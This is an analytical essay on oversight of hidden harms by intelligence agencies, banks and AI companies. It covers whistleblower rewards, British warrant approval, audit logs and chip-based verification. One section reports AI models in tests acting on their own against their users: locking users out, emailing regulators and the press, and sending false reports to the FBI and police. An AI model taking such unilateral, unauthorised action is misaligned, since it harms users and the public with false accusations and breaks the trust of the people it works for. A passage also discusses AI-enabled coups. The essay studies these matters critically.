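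Congress created the SEC's reward programme in 2010, after the financial crisis. The agency pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties when their information leads to penalties above $1 million, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). It received about 27,000 tips in fiscal year 2025, a record, but two people sent 12,000 of them, Morrison Foerster reports in *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for February 2026* (2026). Awards fell from more than $255 million to 47 people in 2024 to about $60 million to 48 people in 2025, according to the law firm Phillips & Cohen.

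In the first quarter of 2026, the SEC denied all 24 claims it decided, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. By August it had awarded more than $88 million to 25 people, according to Wang's (2026) *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*. Those totals give an average of about $3.5 million a person, up from $1.25 million the year before, which is hard to reconcile with the historic low in Wang's title.

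Critics object that rewards attract speculative tips and encourage people to bypass their employer's investigators. Since the award grows with the penalty, an insider may also have a reason to let a fraud grow before reporting it. Britain's financial regulators rejected rewards in 2014, saying there was no evidence that they produced more or better disclosures. The American health care figures are evidence against that view, but the 12,000 tips from two people show that sorting reports can take a lot of work.

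Rewards would be harder to apply to AI companies. Let q be the chance that a report leads to an award, a the whistleblower's share of the penalty, S the size of the penalty and L what the whistleblower expects to lose. For someone who cares only about money, and who is indifferent to risk, reporting pays if

q × a × S > L.

If a whistleblower risks losing $2 million of equity and has a one-in-ten chance of receiving 20 per cent of the penalty, the penalty would have to exceed $100 million for the expected reward to outweigh the loss. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so a single violation would not meet the SEC's threshold for paying rewards, which is more than $1 million. If the conduct is legal, there is no penalty to share. Rewards could still work where an AI company had misled its investors, because the SEC can impose much larger penalties for that. For other hidden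 harms, protecting whistleblowers' equity would probably do more good than offering them a share of a small fine.

### When there are fewer people to speak out

Whistleblowing also requires someone other than the wrongdoer to know about the wrongdoing. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, argue that AI could replace many of the people who would know. Anyone seizing power has always needed soldiers, officials and technicians, who could refuse to help or raise the alarm. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow failed partly because special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building. If AI systems can do these people's work and obey whoever controls them, a few leaders could seize power without persuading anyone else to help.

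The argument also applies to abuses smaller than coups. Stigler's formula for the repeat offender can be used here by replacing the number of offences with the number of insiders. If each insider independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting a scheme in a given year, a surveillance operation with 200 employees has an 87 per cent chance of being exposed that year, while one with five has only about a 5 per cent chance. The organiser of the smaller operation can also choose the five most loyal people. If that cuts each person's chance of reporting to 0.1 per cent, the chance of exposure falls to about 0.5 per cent.

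Real insiders don't decide independently, though, and having many of them doesn't guarantee that one will report misuse. Barclays traders shouted their LIBOR requests across a room, yet none seems to have told the regulator, perhaps because their colleagues were doing the same and profiting from it. A larger group is still more likely to include someone unusual, such as Edward Snowden at the NSA. The loss of witnesses therefore matters most for misuse that would once have needed many people who gained nothing from it and might have found it repugnant.

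The argument is also stronger as a forecast than as a description of AI companies today. Many employees still train, maintain and monitor the models, and an executive who wanted a version without safeguards would probably need some of their help. But AI is taking over parts of that work. Once software also selects which logs people read, someone who controlled it could keep the remaining staff from seeing anything suspicious. A company could counter this by requiring two people from different teams to approve any removal of safeguards, even when a model could do the work alone, so that there would still be witnesses.

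### AI systems as whistleblowers

If AI systems replace the people who might have spoken out, the systems themselves might be able to report wrongdoing. Some have already tried to in tests. Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, described tests in which the model was given evidence of serious wrongdoing, access to email and instructions to act boldly. It sometimes locked users out of systems or wrote to the press and the authorities. In one example, it emailed American regulators about apparently falsified data from a drug trial. Anthropic said the behaviour appeared in artificial conditions unlike ordinary use.

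Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues tested several companies' models more systematically in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025). They gave each model an office task and left evidence of misconduct among the documents. Some model families contacted outsiders far more often than others. Models made reports much more often when told to act morally, and less often when given a more complicated task, or more tools and a detailed procedure to follow. A wrongdoer could use these findings to make a report less likely, for instance by giving the model a long checklist. The models tested are now more than a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

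False reports are the main danger. Andon Labs, which built the vending machine simulation, described an early run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly decided that its business had closed. When the simulation kept charging the usual $2 daily fee, the model wrote to the FBI to report a financial cybercrime. The false murder tip that another Claude model sent to the Philadelphia police shows that such messages can reach real officials. Even a model that made a false report in one of every 100,000 honest tasks would make 10,000 false reports in a billion such tasks.

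A model also has less context than most employees. It may not know that a suspicious document is part of a training exercise, and it often can't ask a colleague. Someone could show it forged records to make it accuse a rival. Companies and individuals would hesitate to give a model their accounts or medical files if it might send them to the police on its own initiative.

AI developers have mostly ruled out whistleblowing by their models. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants the model to behave, says that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders without permission could in principle be right. But it asks Claude to "basically rule out" doing so for now, because the model's judgement is not good enough, mistakes could be serious and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. Claude may still raise concerns with the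 people it is working for, or refuse to continue. OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, tells them not to take on the goal of enforcing laws or morality, and gives whistleblowing as an example.

A policy against AI models reporting suspected wrongdoing is sensible for models used by the public, whose employers and families did not agree to have an AI system judge them. The case for reporting is stronger inside an AI company, where there are few models and staff can know the rules in advance. A model ordered to build profiles of the company's critics could send the order and its evidence to a named investigator, who would check them before anyone was accused. A false alarm would take about an hour of the investigator's time. The investigator would have to answer to someone other than the executives, such as an outside auditor, and would need to know which versions of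 the model the company was running, since an executive could otherwise use a version trained never to report.

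## What uncovered each harm, and which oversight fits it

Leaks and insiders uncovered only three of the eight cases compared below. Auditors, regulators and AI companies' own checks uncovered most of the others. The public sometimes found out long after the harm was detected.

| Case | What was hidden | Who held the records | What first revealed it | Detection lag | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
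| NSA phone records | Collection of most Americans' call records, and unapproved daily searches of them | The NSA | A briefing for Justice Department lawyers (the searches); Snowden's leak (proof of the programme) | About 32 months for the searches; nearly 12 years until the public had proof of the programme | Congress banned bulk collection under Section 215 |
| FBI searches | Improper searches for Americans, and a filter that kept no log | The FBI | Justice Department lawyers | Unknown for the filter | A new default, approval by lawyers, a log for the filter |
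| Crypto AG | Weak ciphers in machines sold to governments | The CIA and the BND | Internal CIA and BND histories that reached journalists | 49 years for Swiss overseers, 50 for the public | A Swiss parliamentary inquiry, after the operation had ended |
| LIBOR | Traders' influence on banks' submissions | The banks | Regulators' demands for the banks' records | More than 4 years for Britain's regulator | A dollar benchmark calculated from actual loans |
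| The Pentagon's use of AI | Possible surveillance of Americans; no misuse has come to light | The Pentagon | A public quarrel over a contract (the risk only) | None to measure | OpenAI tightened its contract |
| Espionage using Claude | Break-ins at a few organisations | Anthropic | Anthropic's monitoring | Up to two weeks | Anthropic banned the accounts and notified targets |
| False tip to the police | That an AI test had produced it | Anthropic | Anthropic's own disclosure | Up to two months | Anthropic suspended live internet access in internal tests |
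| OpenAI's exit agreements | A threat to departing staff's equity | OpenAI and people bound to silence | Exit documents and a former employee who had refused to sign | Unknown | OpenAI withdrew the threat |

In seven of the eight cases, the records were held by the organisation responsible for the harm or suspected of planning it. The exception is the espionage campaign, where Anthropic held evidence of someone else's wrongdoing and had good reason to look for it. That case also had the shortest lag before discovery, but one case can't establish a rule, and these attackers were unusually conspicuous. Some of the harassment OpenAI discovered through a Chinese user's reports was already about two years old.

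Victims discovered almost nothing, apart from OpenAI's departing staff, who could read the threat for themselves.

Outsiders using public information came close to uncovering the harm in two cases, LIBOR and Dual_EC_DRBG, but change came only after internal documents emerged. Discovery did not always end the harm. The phone records programme and the FBI's unlogged filter both stayed available after overseers learned of the problems.

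### The harms that nobody found

The lags are misleading because they come only from cases that somebody found. If an official began misusing a language model in 2023 and kept it secret for as long as the phone records programme was, the misuse will come to light around 2035. The AI cases known today therefore all have short lags, so the contrast between weeks at AI companies and decades at intelligence agencies is not evidence that AI companies are easier to oversee.

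Researchers can sometimes estimate how much they are missing. In 2001 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited about a fifth of large American public companies. Late that year its client Enron collapsed in a fraud scandal, and Andersen soon collapsed too. Its other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to look for old frauds. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) were looking too. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) used this scrutiny to estimate what share of fraud normally comes to light.

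Let F be the share of companies committing fraud, d the chance that a fraud comes to light in normal times, and s the chance that it comes to light under the extra scrutiny. The rate of discovered fraud is F × d among ordinary companies and F × s among Andersen's former clients. Dividing one by the other removes F, which nobody knows:

(F × d) / (F × s) = d / s.

If the scrutiny exposed every fraud, s is 1 and the ratio is d itself.

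The economists compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. One measure was corrections to published accounts, excluding clerical errors. The published figures imply that 51 of the former Andersen clients (14.4 per cent) made such corrections, compared with 117 of the others (4.9 per cent), a ratio of 0.34. For frauds that auditors had helped to expose, the ratio was 0.29, based on only 21 cases. Combining the two measures gave a best estimate of 0.33, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45. So about a third of frauds come to light. On that basis, Dyck and colleagues estimate that 10 per cent of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

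The estimate assumes that the scrutiny exposed every fraud (s = 1) and that Andersen's clients were no more likely to commit fraud than other companies. If the scrutiny missed some frauds, the true detection rate is even lower than a third. The second assumption matters more, because an error there could make hidden fraud look more common than it is. If Andersen's clients had been twice as likely to commit fraud, the true detection rate would be about two-thirds. The economists found no sign of such a difference. Andersen's clients had looked no more fraudulent than others between 1998 and 2000, and from 2004 to 2006, after the special attention had faded, the two groups' rates of discovered misconduct did not differ significantly. The cases were mostly allegations that companies settled out of court, so we can't tell from the study how many people intended to deceive.

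The same method could work for AI misuse that leaves records and involves many similar users. Without waiting for a company to collapse, a regulator could choose 1,000 of an AI provider's 10,000 business customers at random, without warning, and have investigators search their stored prompts. Suppose they find misuse at 30 of the 1,000 (3 per cent), while the provider's ordinary monitoring finds it at 81 of the other 9,000 (0.9 per cent). Ordinary monitoring would then catch about 30 per cent of what a close search can find. Choosing at random would also remove the worry that one group misused AI more to begin with. However, investigators would read a great deal of innocent people's work. Planting fake misuse avoids that but is less realistic.

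The method would not work for misuse inside the leading AI developers, because there are too few of them to compare. It would also fail for passive decryption and unlogged searches, because s would be close to zero however hard the investigators looked. Finding no misuse in either group would then not show how much there was.

### Judges who approve surveillance in advance

Britain has one of the most developed systems for approving secret surveillance in advance. Senior judges called judicial commissioners approve ministers' warrants for the intelligence agencies. They belong to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which also inspects about 600 public bodies, from local councils to MI5, the domestic intelligence agency.

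The judges refused 13 of the roughly 7,200 requests that they had the power to refuse in 2024, according to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). Eight of the 13 were for hacking into particular devices. Refusals were also rare in 2023, according to IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner's 2023 Annual Report* (2025). Such a low rate could mean that officials prepare their requests carefully or that judges approve them with little scrutiny. There is some evidence that the judges do scrutinise requests, since they sought clarification in 93 cases in 2024 and approved most of those once officials had explained or revised the request.

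The commissioners' best-known failure concerned data that MI5 should have deleted. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled on the matter in *(1) Liberty, (2) Privacy International* (2023), a case brought by two campaign groups. MI5 had stored intercepted messages and other data in a computer system without consistently applying the legal rules on deletion. On 18 November 2014 an internal minute recorded that much of MI5's data escaped its deletion policy. Eight days later the commissioner then responsible for interception inspected MI5 and found a good level of compliance.

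MI5 accepts that it should have reported the problem in 2016, but it did not tell IPCO until February 2019. In the meantime, judges approved warrants with incomplete information about how MI5 handled the data, much as the FISA Court had relied on false reports about the alert list. Reuters (2023) reported that the Home Office, whose minister issued the warrants, also failed to make "adequate enquiries".

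Once IPCO knew of the problem, it sent inspectors within three weeks, and in April the commissioner ruled that MI5 had handled the data unlawfully. He warned that judges would probably stop approving MI5's warrants unless it could show it would handle new material lawfully. By October inspectors considered MI5's arrangements adequate. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal cited this response as proof that the system works. It declined to cancel the old warrants or order MI5 to destroy the data, partly because that would damage national security and partly because it had seen no evidence that anyone had suffered harm. The power to refuse warrants was clearly effective once the judges knew what was wrong, but it did not help during the four years when nobody told them.

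A more recent case raises doubts about whether MI5 learned to be frank. MI5 told courts and IPCO that it had neither confirmed nor denied that a violent neo-Nazi, known as Agent X, was its informant. An MI5 officer had in fact told a BBC journalist that he was, according to ABC News' *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts*. The BBC's *MI5 misled watchdog about neo-Nazi spy case* reports that an early draft of an IPCO report contradicted MI5's account, but IPCO rewrote it after MI5 supplied false information. Two official inquiries, one of them MI5's own, cleared the agency of deliberate wrongdoing, but the High Court rejected both, according to the BBC's *MI5 false evidence was a serious failing, Cooper says*. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) says the next investigation, which IPCO oversaw, found "serious and systemic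 failures". The BBC could expose the falsehood because its own reporter was part of the conversation.

Approval in advance suits a small number of serious intrusions that somebody openly requests. It takes up judges' time, delays some urgent work and can give the public false confidence. Sceptics can fairly ask what 13 refusals a year add to the work of agencies' own lawyers, especially since the FBI's improper searches fell sharply without a judge approving each one. Officials probably also write more careful requests when they know an independent judge will read them, but nobody has measured the size of this effect. Judges could not approve every question staff ask a language model, so for everyday use of AI they would have to approve whole projects or data sets and leave individual questions to auditors.

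IPCO has begun to prepare for that. In 2024 it defined which AI systems fall within its remit, including AI features inside ordinary office software, and its inspectors now use the definition to identify such systems. It has not yet published findings on how the agencies use these systems.

### Records and random inspections

A log is most useful to an auditor when the people it might incriminate can't edit it. For searches of archives and for AI models used inside a company, the law could require a copy to go to a court or regulator. But the copy would itself be dangerous. A foreign spy who obtained a log of the FBI's searches, for example, would learn whom the bureau suspects.

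A cheaper method leaves the log where it is. Each day the organisation sends an outside body a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. An auditor who later receives the log can recalculate the code and compare it with the one sent earlier. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from MIRI, a research institute in Berkeley, proposes a similar idea. Devices attached to a data centre's network would capture evidence of what its computers were doing, the operator would commit to its records in advance, and inspectors would check a random sample. A fingerprint can't prove that the log was complete when the fingerprint was made, so it would not have exposed the FBI's filter.

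Destroying evidence is already a crime, and regulators obtained the banks' emails without holding copies beforehand. These are good reasons to leave banks' records with the banks, but much weaker reasons to leave records with an agency that can classify them, or with a developer whose unreleased model no regulator knows about.

Inspectors also have to visit offices, where they could test the system itself as well as read the log. If they chose one office in 50 at random each week, every office would have about a 65 per cent chance of at least one visit in a year (1 − 0.98⁵² ≈ 0.65). IPCO carried out 393 inspections in 2024, though it did not choose them at random. Its budget for 2025–26 was £15.31 million, about 4 per cent less than the year before, and it warned that further cuts would probably mean less frequent or less thorough inspections, or slower decisions on police requests for communications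 data.

Inspectors also depend on the bodies they inspect to give them access. In 2023 the Foreign Secretary refused to show the commissioner certain documents, the first such refusal by any public authority. The commissioner did not get them until September 2024.

Inspectors usually find more problems by following up complaints than by choosing offices at random, so ordinary regulators concentrate on complaints and known risks. But hidden harms produce few complaints. Random inspections are also needed to measure how common a problem is, because inspections prompted by tips show only that it exists. Regulators would do best to assign some inspectors to each kind of inspection.

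### Telling the victims and the public

Telling people afterwards that somebody searched their messages lets them complain about a harm that would otherwise stay hidden. It would also give plaintiffs like those who challenged Section 702 the proof they lacked.

British law allows for this, but the commissioner must inform someone of an error only if it caused them significant harm or prejudice and telling them is in the public interest. In 2024 nobody qualified, although the intelligence agencies alone reported 333 errors, up from 222 the year before. Much of the rise came from MI5 checking more closely the reasons its staff gave for searching large data sets, and most of the errors it found there were typing mistakes. The commissioner investigated nine potentially serious errors involving communications data, in which police trying to help someone in danger went to the wrong address. He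 decided that the people there had not suffered significant harm. They at least knew that the police had come, but someone whose messages an analyst opened without good reason would not know about it, and so could not argue that the harm was significant.

Notifying the person affected can warn a suspect or reveal a source, and an agency that holds only an email address may have to intrude further to find out whose it is. For a mistyped phone number, it is reasonable to delete the data and tell the commissioner without notifying the person. The case for sending a letter is much stronger when an official deliberately searched for someone without justification, even if the letter has to wait until an investigation ends. Notification wouldn't help with a harm like the LIBOR manipulation, where nobody could work out whom to notify.

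Publication works better for secret rules than for secret searches. Americans could not debate the secret interpretation of Section 215 until they knew about it. Deadlines for publishing such decisions are easy to enact, but governments miss them, as the US government did with the FISA Court's ruling of March 2026. Publication can be slow even without a dispute. The commissioner sent the report on 2024 to the British prime minister in July 2025, and the government published it that December.

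A deadline would be harder to ignore if missing it had a consequence, such as barring the court from renewing the surveillance until the government had published the court's last ruling. But a clerical delay could then interrupt valuable intelligence work, and officials might meet the deadline by publishing a ruling that was almost entirely redacted. Secret oversight can correct breaches of a known rule. IPCO made MI5 repair its data handling by threatening its warrants, which worked without publicity. But when an agency and its overseers secretly agree on a doubtful reading of the law, as happened with the phone records, neither has much reason to reopen the question.

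### Making misuse harder

The FBI's new default, the new dollar benchmark and stronger ciphers all reduce harm without anyone having to catch an offender. Such prevention works far better than anything else against passive decryption, and it also helps with accidents, which penalties do little to deter.

It imposes a different burden, much of which falls on honest people. Thousands of organisations have to replace a doubtful cipher, and an analyst may miss a useful message because the software no longer searches everything. Ordinary enforcement punishes only offenders, so it is the better choice wherever investigators have a fair chance of finding them.

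Prevention also depends on someone disclosing the flaw. In Britain, IPCO provides an outside check by overseeing how GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, decides whether to disclose the flaws it finds.

### Chips that report how they are used

Some researchers want to build oversight into the hardware that runs AI. According to the United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025), computing power is one of the most promising places to check what AI developers are doing, partly because advanced AI can't do without it. Chips are also easier to keep track of than software, which anyone can copy. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe four ways in which chips could help:

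- A meter inside the chip could count its calculations and sign the total with a secret key that never leaves the chip. Anyone with the matching public key could confirm that the figure came from that chip and that nobody had changed it.
- Chips could identify one another before exchanging data, which would let an auditor confirm how many are working together. They could also refuse to connect beyond a set number.
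- A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering a message from a server at a known location. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away.
- A chip could stop working after a certain number of calculations unless its owner obtained a new licence from a regulator.

The meter is the most useful of these for hidden harms. An auditor could compare a developer's log of internal use with the meter's signed totals of computing power consumed, which the developer could not simply edit.

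But a meter measures the amount of work and reveals little about its purpose. A model that summarises a million case files does much the same calculations whether the files belong to patients or to dissidents. Searching an archive also takes very little computing power compared with training a leading model, which is what these proposals mainly target. A small abuse would be indistinguishable from the ordinary variation in a large data centre's workload, and one that used an open-weight model on a few older chips would go undetected. O'Gara and colleagues also discuss checking particular facts about a job inside a sealed part of the chip, such as which data went into a model, without showing the auditor the data. Doing this across thousands of chips is still a research problem, as is protecting the chips from an owner who physically holds them and may have a government's resources.

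A government could use the same features to spy on people or silence them. A regulator could withhold licences from a newspaper, an opposition party or another country. O'Gara and colleagues warn that careless designs could increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activity. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* calls the loss of privacy in the name of AI governance one of the worst possible outcomes, but suggests that sealed areas on chips could let outsiders check a computer's work without seeing private data. *Faster AI diffusion through hardware based verification*, from the American think tank IFP, goes further and argues that such hardware would remove the need to choose between tolerating misuse and accepting intrusive oversight.

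That is too optimistic. Sealed hardware can limit what an inspector sees, but someone must still decide which facts the chips have to prove and who holds the keys. If one government agency makes those decisions in secret, the hardware creates another opportunity for hidden misuse. Chips that only report would be much safer than chips that a regulator can switch off, and a public list of what they report would let outsiders notice if anything was added.

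A regulator may not need special chips to oversee a developer in its own country, because it could get much of the same information from the developer's electricity bills, chip purchases and data centre records, and could question the staff under oath. That would be cheaper and could start sooner. Signed measurements are more useful between countries that don't trust each other, because neither could send investigators to question the other's engineers.
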